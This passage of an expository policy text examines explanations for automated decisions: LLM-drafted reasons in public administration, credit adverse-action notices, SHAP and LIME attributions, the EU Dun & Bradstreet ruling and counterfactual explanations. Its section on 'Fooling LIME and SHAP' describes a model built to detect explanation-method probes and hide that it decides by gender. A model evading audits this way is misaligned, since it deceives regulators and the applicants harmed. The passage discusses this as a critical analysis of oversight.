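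Agencies may also be tempted to use generated reasons to make a decision look considered. Writing a page about an applicant's circumstances used to take an official some time, so the page was modest evidence that somebody had thought about them. A language model can produce the same page in seconds, for a refusal or an approval, whether or not anybody has opened the file. Abiri recommends short letters of reasons as a way to win recognition for automated decisions, but language models make such letters easier to produce and weaker evidence that anybody considered the case. Under Canada's disclaimer, an officer's verification is supposed to supply that evidence, but Adé's lawyer asked how any human being could have read that description and thought it matched his client.

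### Whether officials' reasons are any better

A forum can test an official's reasons in ways that do not work on a model's. Rejecting a model's reasons because they were composed after the fact may still look like the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues described, since officials also make decisions first and find reasons afterwards, and a supervisor or lawyer may write the final text. But lawyers were able to question Fox and McDonald under oath and compare their testimony with emails from the time. McDonald said he had been the final decider, yet he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones. McMahon took this as evidence that he had not really decided. Asking ChatGPT about the plastics project a year later would have achieved little, because the model keeps no memory of its earlier computation and would write a new rationale from whatever text the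 lawyers gave it, possibly with different weights.

An official can also adopt a reason by making the decision depend on it. If the reason turns out to be false, the official has to find another lawful ground or change the decision, and may have to answer for the mistake. An official can adopt a sentence that a model drafted in this way, provided she has checked it and has the power to decide otherwise. In the two North American cases, the department reopened Adé's file when her lawyer showed that the stated duties were not hers, but Fox and Cavanaugh went ahead even after McDonald pointed out that some rationales had nothing to do with DEI. The cancellations therefore can't have depended on the rationales.

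Officials also put invented material in their decisions. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that a Canadian judge found that a phantom citation undermined a decision to remove a man's refugee status. A reader who looks up a citation and finds that it doesn't exist has discovered a defect in the decision, whether a person or a model invented the citation.

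### Checking a letter against the statute

Few applicants have a lawyer to make these comparisons, and an agency that sends thousands of letters a week cannot have an expert reread every one. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, propose automating part of this work. Their method checks whether the explanation in a benefit notice fits the law. It does not examine how the agency reached its decision, so it can be used whether a caseworker, a simple program or a language model wrote the notice.

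Their example is CalFresh, California's food assistance program. They first had a language model, OpenAI's o1, translate the program's regulations into logical rules, each with a reference to its source. One rule is that a household is not eligible if its gross income exceeds the limit for its size. The same model translates the reasons in a notice into the same vocabulary, and the researchers add the facts of the case. A solver, a program that works by strict logic, then determines whether all the statements can be true together. If they can't, it identifies a small set of rules that produces the contradiction.

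In one real case, a county ended a man's food benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. He received 728.11 dollars a month from his job and 1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, for a total of 2,678.41, which exceeded the limit of 2,082. The rule, the facts, the stated reason and the outcome were consistent, so the notice passed the solver's check. The researchers then changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the reason, so that the notice granted benefits because the man earned too much. The solver reported a contradiction and identified the income rule.

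They did this with 50 appeal cases, ten for each of five topics, including income, residency and citizenship. The system distinguished the original notices from the altered ones every time on four topics and 90% of the time on the fifth, student status. It was worse at naming the relevant provision, scoring between 0.51 for income and 0.83 for citizenship on a scale where 1 is perfect.

This is a promising demonstration, but the altered notices were much easier to catch than most real mistakes would be. Agencies hardly ever tell people that they qualify because they earn too much, and are more likely to apply the wrong limit. The hearing record in the man's case contains two limits, 1,354 dollars for ordinary households and 2,082 for those with a special status, and his income exceeded both. For someone with 1,800 dollars, the notice would be right under one limit and wrong under the other.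 The solver would judge the notice correctly only if the rules and the person's status had been translated correctly, and a language model does much of that translation. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that translation errors can affect the result, and that no such set of rules can fully capture the discretionary judgements in welfare law.

A notice can also be consistent with the rule it cites and still be unlawful. The widowed pensioners whom BOSCO rejected in Spain may well have earned more than the income limit. If a letter gave this as the reason, a checker that looked only at the income rule would pass it. To catch the mistake, the checker would also need the rule that entitles pensioners to the discount on other grounds, and the fact that the applicant was a pensioner.

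The most serious gap is that the solver cannot check whether the information it receives about an applicant is true. If Adé's file had listed her work as wiring control circuits, refusing her on that ground would have been logical. Her lawyer found the error by comparing the letter with what she had submitted.

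## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Kémy Adé's lawyer could disprove the reason given for the Canadian refusal because it was specific. American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, so consumer credit is the longest-running trial of mandatory explanation. The rules date from a time when many lenders used scorecards that an employee could add up by hand, and they now also apply to credit decisions made with machine learning.

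### What Congress wanted from the notices

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, religion, national origin, age and a few other grounds, and required lenders to explain their refusals. The detailed rules are in Regulation B. Since 2011 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, has been responsible for that regulation and for the official comments on how to apply it.

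The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular on complex algorithms, lists the purposes that Congress and the courts have given for these notices. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination, since lenders know they will have to explain a refusal. They are also meant to show applicants what they could improve and let them correct the record if the lender relied on wrong information. Congress also hoped that informed borrowers would make lenders compete harder. The law therefore aims to help people contest decisions and to give them recourse, but also to change what lenders do before they decide, which would benefit even applicants who ignore the notice.

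### What a notice has to contain

A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give its reasons in writing or tell the applicant how to get them. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account or makes its terms worse.

A lender must give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. It may not just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. In 1983, in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.*, a federal appeals court held that even "credit references are insufficient" was not specific enough. Regulation B includes sample forms that list common reasons, but a lender whose actual reason is not listed may not tick the closest one instead.

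According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official comments on this part of the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. If a factor such as the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even if it will puzzle her. If she passes the lender's credit scoring but an employee then turns her down, the reasons must come from the employee's review. The comments don't set a number of reasons but advise that more than four are unlikely to help.

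These rules require a faithful explanation but very little detail. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that she has lived at her address for too short a time. It also does not have to disclose the figure it used, how many points she lost, or what would have been enough. Vredenburgh's right to an explanation would require the institution to say why it considers a factor relevant, which American lenders do not have to do.

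Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, partly fills the gap. A lender that relied on a credit report has to disclose this, and the applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute what is in it. If she has never missed a payment and the notice cites "delinquent credit obligations", she has good reason to check the report for errors.

### Two correct answers from one score

Suppose a lender calculates

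score = 2 × payment history + 3 × account age

and approves everyone with at least 31 points. An applicant has 4 for payment history and 5 for account age, which gives her 8 + 15 = 23 points, and the lender refuses her. It now has to decide which input was the main reason.

Account age gave her more points than payment history did, but that does not show which one held her back. To find out, the lender needs to compare her points with those of other applicants. The official comments say it may use the average points of applicants at or just above the pass mark, or those of all applicants. Suppose these averages are as follows.

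| | Payment history | Account age |
|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 4 | 5 |
| Average near the pass mark | 7 | 6 |
| Points she lost by comparison | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Average of all applicants | 6 | 8 |
| Points she lost by comparison | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

The main reason for the applicant's refusal is her payment history if the lender compares her with people who barely passed, and the age of her accounts if it compares her with all applicants. Both reasons are accurate, and the lender may send either. With only two inputs it would probably list both, but a real scorecard has many more, and the choice of comparison group can determine which four the lender lists.

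The choice also affects what she does next. If the notice cites payment history, she may work to raise it to 7, the average for applicants near the pass mark. Her score would rise to 29, and the lender would refuse her again. If the notice cites account age and she waits until it reaches 8, she would have 32 points and pass. Neither notice includes this information. A counterfactual explanation would, but the regulation does not require one.

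### Dividing the blame in a complex model

The scorecard makes this calculation easy because each input adds its own points. In a model like Rotterdam's, the effect of one input depends on the others, so the lender cannot multiply a gap by a fixed weight. Many developers instead use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017) popularised it for machine learning under the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

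The idea is to start with the comparison applicant's values and switch them one at a time to the refused applicant's, recording how much the score changes at each step. Since the order of the switches can matter, the method averages over every possible order. For input i, out of n inputs in total, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the comparison values. The second bracket is the change in output from switching input i to the applicant's value after the inputs in S have been switched. The first bracket is the share of all possible switching orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

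Suppose the lender's new model uses the same formula but subtracts 4 points from anyone with payment history below 5 and account age below 6. The refused applicant now scores 19. The comparison applicant, with payment history of 7 and account age of 6, still scores 32, which leaves a difference of 13 points to explain.

- If payment history switches first, the score falls from 32 to 26. Switching account age then brings it down to 19, because the penalty now applies. Payment history costs 6 points and account age 7.
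- If account age switches first, the score falls from 32 to 29, and switching payment history brings it down to 19. Account age costs 3 points and payment history 10.

Averaging the two orders gives payment history 8 points and account age 5. Each has taken half of the penalty that they caused together.

Developers like the method because it satisfies four conditions that seem fair, and Shapley proved that no other method satisfies all four. The shares add up to the whole difference, inputs that always have the same effect get the same share, and an input that never changes the output gets a share of zero. If a model's score is the sum of two smaller models' scores, an input's share is the sum of its shares in those models.

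None of these conditions determines whom to compare the applicant with. For the original scorecard, the Shapley values are 6 and 3 against the first average and 4 and 9 against the second, as before. The lender has to choose a baseline before the formula can divide the difference.

Thirty inputs form more than a billion sets, so software for general models estimates the answer from a sample. Fast exact methods exist for decision trees, but they also depend on choices about how to treat the missing inputs. Some of the mixed profiles match almost no real people, as in the journalists' tests in Rotterdam.

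### Why attributions can be poor evidence against a lender

Other attribution methods often give different answers from SHAP. One popular alternative, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, runs them through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on data that included German loan applications. The methods often differed on which inputs mattered most and in what order. Most of the 25 data scientists interviewed had met such disagreements in their work. The researchers found that practitioners had no principled way to resolve these disagreements, and that many relied on a favourite method.

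Methods can disagree without all being wrong, because they may address different questions, as the two baselines do. But when they disagree, a lender can try several and send the reasons it finds least embarrassing, and an applicant who sees only the result cannot tell that the lender did this.

A lender could also build a model to deceive a particular explanation method, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Both methods test a model on artificial applicants, which tend to look different from real ones, so the researchers trained a detector to tell the two apart. Their model for the German loan data decided by gender alone when the detector classified an applicant as real, and used a harmless input instead when it classified the applicant as artificial. LIME and SHAP then often attributed the decisions to the harmless input, though the trick worked more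 reliably against LIME. The experiment is not evidence that any lender has done this, and a regulator who compared the approval rates of real men and women would still detect the discrimination.

Even an accurate attribution may not tell an applicant whether an older account would raise her score, though she may assume it would if account age counted against her. In the scorecard it would, but a flexible model might have learned a curve that falls between five and six years and rises only after that. If her account is five years old, its age lowers her score compared with an average of eight years, but waiting a year would lower her score further.

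Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorems apply to SHAP because they cover methods whose shares add up to the whole difference and which treat sums of models as Shapley required. For sufficiently flexible models, using these shares to infer how the output would respond to a change in an input may be no better than guessing. This is because the shares depend on a comparison with other values, possibly far from the applicant's, and a flexible model can behave in almost any way near the applicant's values without changing the shares.

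The theorems concern what can happen across a broad class of models, so they do not show that attributions mislead in every model a bank uses. A lender can rule out the dip by requiring its model never to lower the score as accounts get older. It can also follow the researchers' suggestion to decide exactly what it wants to know and then run the model on the relevant changes. For example, it can enter six years as the age of the accounts to find out whether a sixth year would help.

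Some evidence from credit models is also encouraging. FinRegLab, a research organisation, and the Stanford economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested several companies' explanation tools for *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). Some tools reliably identified inputs that were related to the refusals, although no tool was best for every purpose. In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025), Letoffe, Huang and Marques-Silva proposed a new definition of SHAP scores that avoids known examples in which the usual scores rank inputs misleadingly. Such mathematical improvements help lenders that want to find the right reasons for a refusal.

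*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) raises the concern that lenders may choose explanations that serve their own interests. A developer looking for faults in her own model has good reason to use the most revealing method, but a bank explaining a refusal to someone who might sue has an interest in giving reasons that are hard to dispute. The bank also controls the model, the explanation method and the baseline, and for a complex model there is often no single correct attribution that a court could hold it to. The paper adds that a regulator with enough access to check the explanations would have little need for them, because it could test the model directly.

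This is a strong argument against relying on attributions alone, but the notices still have some use. A lender that cites missed payments commits itself to a claim about the applicant's record that she can check, whatever the lender's motives were.

### Proving where an explanation came from

Cryptography can limit a self-interested lender's ability to cheat. Kroll and colleagues proposed using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to show that an organisation had applied a fixed rule without revealing the rule. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to explanations generated by versions of LIME.

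The lender first publishes a commitment to its model's weights and to the settings of the explanation method. When it refuses an applicant, it sends her the decision, the explanation and a proof. Her software, or a consumer group's, can verify that the committed model produced the decision and that the explanation came from correctly applying the agreed method to that model.

This would stop a lender from using one model for decisions and a more presentable one for explanations, or from switching baselines between applicants to suit itself. But the lender could still commit in advance to whichever baseline generally gives more convenient reasons, and every proof would be valid. A model built like Slack and colleagues' could also pass, since LIME would produce the harmless explanation for it. To prevent both, a regulator would have to choose the explanation method and inspect or test the model.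 The proof also does not establish that the credit report was right about the applicant's missed payments.

### Whether the notices have helped

Lenders have been sending these notices for half a century, but there is little direct evidence about what the notices achieve. Because the law applies to every lender, there is no obvious comparison group of refused applicants who lack the right to reasons. The effect on discrimination is also hard to isolate, because Congress introduced the notices in the same amendments that extended the ban on credit discrimination to cover race.

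For a 2012 report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people check their credit reports with a researcher's help. About a quarter found at least one error that might matter, 13% saw their credit score change after they disputed errors, and about 5% saw a change large enough that they might have been offered a cheaper car loan. This suggests that refusal notices could help people find and correct errors. But these participants had expert help and went through the whole report, whereas a refused applicant may have only a phrase like "length of credit history" to go on.

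The best evidence on improving credit comes from an experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, reported in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021). Some of them received messages saying they could view their credit score. This group made fewer late payments, and its scores rose slightly. This suggests that personal information about credit can change behaviour, but it supports notices of refusal less strongly, because they arrive after an application has failed and need not include anything the person can act on.

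### The Bureau's withdrawn guidance

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB said that the law makes no exception for complex models, so a lender may not use one if its complexity prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. The Bureau also warned that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is.

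A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), dealt with lenders that use AI and pick reasons from the sample checklist. According to a summary by a bankers' association, ICBA's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI* (2023), lenders may not use the listed reasons if they differ from the actual ones. For example, if a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient income" would probably not be an acceptable reason.

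The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gave general reasons and did not specifically call its reading of the credit law mistaken. It said it wanted to issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its own enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed both circulars in June 2026.

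*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a May 2026 circular with the same message, but the Bureau does not appear to have announced one. The description closely matches the 2022 circular, so Liput may have mistaken that circular for a new one. Liput runs a company that sells risk management tools to lenders.

The withdrawal had less legal effect than it might seem. The act still requires specific reasons, and the official comments still require those reasons to describe the factors that the lender actually used. A lender that cannot identify those factors probably cannot comply. Refused applicants can sue, and states and other federal agencies can enforce parts of consumer finance law. But the Bureau is now less likely to question lenders about their reasons, which matters because an applicant can rarely tell from a notice that its reasons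 are false.

A later rule change affects what applicants can do with an accurate reason for refusal. In April 2026 the Bureau amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the new version removes all references to disparate impact, the principle that a neutral-looking rule can be discriminatory because of its effects. Suppose a lender's notices accurately cite length of residence, and this criterion excludes far more Black applicants than white ones without predicting repayment well. Under the amended regulation, that pattern would no longer count as discrimination by itself. The firm says it is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's interpretation of the act. Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback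 of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community development organisations had sued on 29 October to challenge the changes.

Some states are asking for more than the federal notice contains. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose that they used AI, show refused customers all the data they used to deny the loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. An applicant whose notice cites account age could then see that the bank had recorded her oldest account as five years old when it is fifteen.

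## The Dun & Bradstreet ruling and the European right to an explanation

Credit law requires American lenders to give reasons for their decisions. In the European Union the duty comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to most uses of personal data. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where a company or authority makes such a decision, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether that phrase gave people a right to an explanation of the decision made about them, until a dispute over a phone contract worth 10 euros a month settled much of the argument.

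### A good rating and a refusal

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with a woman identified in court papers as CK because an automated check by a credit agency, now named Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had found her not creditworthy. When CK asked how the agency had assessed her, it told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The agency would not give more detail because it regarded its method as a trade secret.

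Even if true, "equal weighting" explains very little. Suppose the agency scores a person's age, sex and address from 0 to 100 and averages the scores, and the operator accepts anyone with an average of at least 60. Someone who scores 80 for age, 70 for sex and 0 for address averages 50 and is rejected. All three inputs have the same weight, but she was rejected because of her address, and she could not tell this from the agency's answer.

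The Austrian data protection authority sided with CK. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that the credit agency had broken the law by failing to give her meaningful information, or at least proper reasons for withholding it. The agency still sent her nothing. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused because it thought the agency had already told her enough. She then went to Vienna's administrative court, which had to specify what information the agency must give her and appointed a university professor to advise on this.

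The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), as that court is called, reported the expert's minimum list when it referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice:

- the data about CK that the agency had used as factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced her score
- the value that the agency gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as a range of ages

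For each factor, the expert also wanted to know where the next higher or lower value began. CK could then have seen, for example, that she would have received more points if she had been two years older.

All of this could still be untrue, so the expert added a test. The agency would have to list everyone it had scored by the same method in the six months before and after it scored CK, with a minimum of 100 people. It would also have to document how it had reached each score, though the court could reduce this to a sample of at least 25. If the results cast doubt on the formula, an expert would get access to the agency's computers.

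That is a lot of work for a 10-euro contract, and the comparison list would contain other people's personal data. But the court had reason to be suspicious. The agency said it had rated CK highly, while the operator had refused her because of the agency's rating. The court thought the agency's account was very likely false.

### What the judges decided

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The Court derived this right from the purpose of the information, which is to help people use their GDPR rights to express their view of an automated decision and contest it. They cannot do either properly if they do not understand the reasons for the decision.

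A company must therefore explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful. If the agency sent CK a score based on equal weighting but the operator received a different score, the agency has to explain how it arrived at the score the operator received.

The Court of Justice says in paragraph 59 of the judgment that a company cannot satisfy the duty merely by sending a complex formula or by describing every step in detail, since neither is concise and intelligible enough. This protects CK from an unintelligible answer, but it also lets the agency argue that she has no claim to the formula, which was on the expert's list. The Court quotes official guidelines under which a company does not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm. It did not rule out a national court ordering disclosure of a formula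 alongside a plain account.

Under paragraph 61, people must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and a complex calculation does not relieve the company of its duty to explain. The American CFPB took the same view of complex credit models in a circular it later withdrew. Under paragraph 62, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the word "could" leaves the court free to ask for more.

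Before the judges decided, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) argued in his independent opinion, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that people should be able to verify that the explanation was true. They should see an objectively verifiable link between the method, the criteria and the result, including how much weight each criterion had. The judgment follows much of the opinion but does not repeat this requirement. It points out that people can check their personal data under a separate part of Article 15, which gives them access to that data. CK could therefore find out whether the agency had her address right, but it would be much harder for her to establish whether the agency had told her the truth about what it did with her address.

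The rules on trade secrets partly make up for this. An agency that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see (paragraphs 74 to 76). A regulator that holds the formula can test the explanation against it, even if CK never sees the formula. The ruling also ended an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. Spain's Supreme Court went further that September and ordered the release of BOSCO's code, but it was applying a different law to a program that belonged to the state.

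### Whether a score is a decision

Credit agencies used to argue that Article 22 did not concern them, because they only supplied a score and the bank or phone company made the decision. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Richard de la Tour's summary, the Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract.

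Without the SCHUFA ruling, the duty to explain would often have fallen on a company that did not know how the score was produced. A bank that receives a score of 403 can say that 403 was too low, but only the credit agency knows why the score was not higher. The ruling addresses this commercial version of the problem of many hands by making the agency answer for its own contribution.

A person seeking an explanation still needs to show that somebody relied on the score. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled on a man's request to a credit agency. A mail-order company had looked up the agency's rating of him in 2019. A lower court had ordered the agency to explain its logic, because such companies generally treat these scores as decisive. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the order because the mere possibility that the company had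 relied on the score was not enough. The lower court should have established that there had been an actual decision, that it was largely based on the score, and that it had seriously affected the man.

The court's reading fits the wording of the GDPR, but it creates a difficulty when a shop quietly declines to offer a customer payment by invoice. The customer may not know that a decision was made, let alone that a score determined it. The GDPR does require companies to tell people about automated decisions, so the right works much better where companies comply.

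### What Austrian companies have to say now

Two weeks after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade association for credit agencies that it now expected a high standard. A general description of scoring would probably not be enough, and the information had to relate to the individual case. The authority also reminded the agencies that it could fine them.

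Later that year the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) decided a complaint about a contract for electricity and gas. In October 2023 a broker had filled in an energy supplier's online form for a customer. Within a minute the customer received one email welcoming him and another rejecting him because of his credit. The supplier, which gets up to 10,000 applications a month, had relied on a "RiskIndicator" from the credit agency KSV1870. The customer then wrote to the agency, saying he would sue to have false or incomplete data corrected. The agency rechecked his score by hand and improved it, long before anyone had given him an adequate explanation. The supplier eventually offered him different terms, but by then he had signed a less favourable contract elsewhere.

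Following the SCHUFA ruling, the Datenschutzbehörde held that the agency had subjected the complainant to an unlawful automated decision. It dismissed the same claim against the supplier, although the supplier had sent the refusal. It also found that neither company had explained the logic involved, and gave both four weeks to do so. They had to disclose which specific data and which mathematical and statistical principles had produced the score, how each input had influenced it, and what the score could mean for a contract, all in terms that an average person would understand. These requirements go considerably further than those paragraph 62 of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment might impose.

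Magenta's *Erklärung über die involvierte Logik in der Bonitätsprüfung bei T-Mobile Austria GmbH* (2026) is an example of the general explanation a phone operator now gives its customers. Magenta obtains scores from the agency CRIF. One of them uses payment records and a person's age, sex, name and addresses, but not income or wealth. Magenta warns that the score may change when someone moves house, because missed payments are more common in some areas than in others. It describes the exact calculation as CRIF's trade secret and says that a refused applicant can have a person review the result.

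This is more informative than what CK received. A customer can ask why her sex should affect whether she gets a phone, and if she is refused, she can suspect that her address was the reason. She still cannot tell how much either factor counted in her case. A general notice does not have to cover that, but by the authority's standard, she should be told if she asks.

### Article 86 and the digital omnibus

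Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. It applies when someone uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask whoever used the system for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. High-risk systems include most that assess job applicants, creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits.

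Article 86 covers cases that the GDPR may not, because the decision does not have to be solely automated. If a caseworker considers a fraud score along with other evidence and decides for herself, the claimant may have no right under Article 22 of the GDPR but could rely on Article 86. Article 86 adds nothing where the GDPR already gives a right to an explanation, as it did for CK. It would probably not apply to BOSCO either, since the AI Act is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people.

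The rules for these high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new date of 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets requirements for them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it is debatable whether people can already use it. A company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the definition applies.

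Another part of the omnibus would amend the GDPR. Under the Commission's proposal, a company could use a solely automated decision when necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made the same decision. The energy supplier, which argued that nobody could assess 10,000 applications a month by hand, would welcome that change. Companies could also reject access requests made for purposes other than protecting the person's data. They might use this against a customer who wants an explanation in order to win a contract, although the Court of Justice regards contesting the decision as the main purpose of the explanation. The proposal would not change the wording about "the logic involved".

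### How a counterfactual can hide an error

Paragraph 62 of the judgment gives companies a reason to prefer counterfactual explanations, which are short and do not reveal the formula. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed them in 2017, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with the GDPR in mind. Their method looks for the nearest input that would have changed the output. If x is the applicant's data, f the model and y′ the result she wanted, a computer searches for the altered data x′ that minimise

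λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the model's output for the altered data is still far from the wanted result, y′, and the second measures how much the data have changed. The computer raises λ, the weight on the first term, until the output is close enough to y′. To compare changes in different inputs, the authors suggest dividing each change by that input's typical spread among applicants (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the scaled changes. The search only requires running the model, so it works even if nobody can interpret the model.

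Now suppose a lender calculates

score = 10 × monthly income in thousands of euros + 2 × years in current job

and approves everyone with at least 35 points. An applicant earns 3,000 euros and has been in her job for four years. She should get 30 + 8 = 38 points and the loan. But a clerk typed 2,000 euros, so she gets 28 points and a refusal. She is 7 points short, and either input could supply them.

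| | Change needed | Typical spread | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 700 euros more | 500 euros | 1.4 |
| Years in job | 3.5 years more | 4 years | 0.875 |

The nearest change that would have led to approval is in the applicant's years of employment, so the lender writes, "If you had been in your job for seven and a half years, we would have approved your loan." The statement is true and describes the model faithfully. The applicant, who has been there for only four years, sees nothing wrong and decides to wait. If the letter had said that she needed an income of 2,700 euros, she would have noticed the mistake at once, because she earns more than that.

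Her chance of discovering the error depends on how much job tenure varies among other people. If the typical spread were two years, the distance for job tenure would be 1.75, and the letter would name her income.

Huang and Grote make the same point with the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. They argue that it would be easier for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct. European law already allows for this, since the applicant can request her data under Article 15. An answer that met the conditions of the Austrian energy decision would have to include the figure of 2,000 euros. If a company sends only a counterfactual, she has to think of asking for the data herself.

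### Improving the next decision or overturning the last one

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell thought that counterfactuals would also help people contest decisions. Huang and Grote are more pessimistic. They think counterfactuals are better suited to recourse, which means getting a better decision next time, because recourse and contesting a decision require different information. Someone who contests a decision suspects a mistake, and the company may prefer that she not find it. At this stage, she needs only enough evidence of a possible error to justify a review, not proof.

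A person complaining of discrimination usually needs a counterfactual about something she cannot change, whereas recourse requires one about something she can. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom the employer's model would have accepted if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The extra year may be the smaller change, in which case a search for the nearest counterfactual would return it and leave out race. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if it is not the nearest, because what counts as near is often arbitrary.

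There may be many true counterfactuals to choose from. A model might accept a white man while rejecting both white women and men of other races, so testing race and sex separately is not enough. Ten yes-or-no characteristics that an employer should not use give 1,023 combinations to test. A company that picks a single counterfactual can choose a harmless one, as American lenders can with feature attributions.

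Finding some mistakes also requires knowledge from outside the model. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man will suffer from chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" gives him grounds to object, provided he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern does not fit him.

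Even as advice, a counterfactual can mislead. Suppose an applicant really does earn 2,000 euros and has been in the same job for four years. The lender tells him he would have needed 2,700 euros, so he finds a new job that pays exactly that. His years in the job fall to zero, and his score drops from 28 to 27. The counterfactual assumed that everything else would stay the same, which rarely happens. The model may also change in the meantime. Magenta tells customers that their score can change even when their own data have not, because it also depends on CRIF's general statistics.

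### Letting people try their own changes

Huang and Grote propose that affected people should be able to choose several changes and test them on the model. Kenji could test the effect of race, and the vegan patient could test the effect of his diet. This would make it harder for a company to give only the answer that suits it. Since many people would not know what to try, a caseworker would help them, as the free experts would in Vredenburgh's proposal.

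The idea seems sound for discrimination, where the person often has a suspicion to test. For the applicant with the mistyped income, it would help if the screen showed the lender's figures before she changed them, so that she could see the 2,000 euros without having to test anything. The proposal is philosophical and includes no trial, so it is not yet known how many errors people would find or what the caseworkers would cost.

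Unlimited tests would let people reconstruct the model. The invented lender's rule has two weights, so anyone who could enter data and see the exact score could work out the whole formula with three well-chosen tests. Yes-or-no answers would slow this down, and a larger model would take many more tests. Some models could also reveal information about the people in their training data. Huang and Grote therefore accept a limit on the number of tests, although this makes it more likely that someone will run out of tests before finding the mistake.

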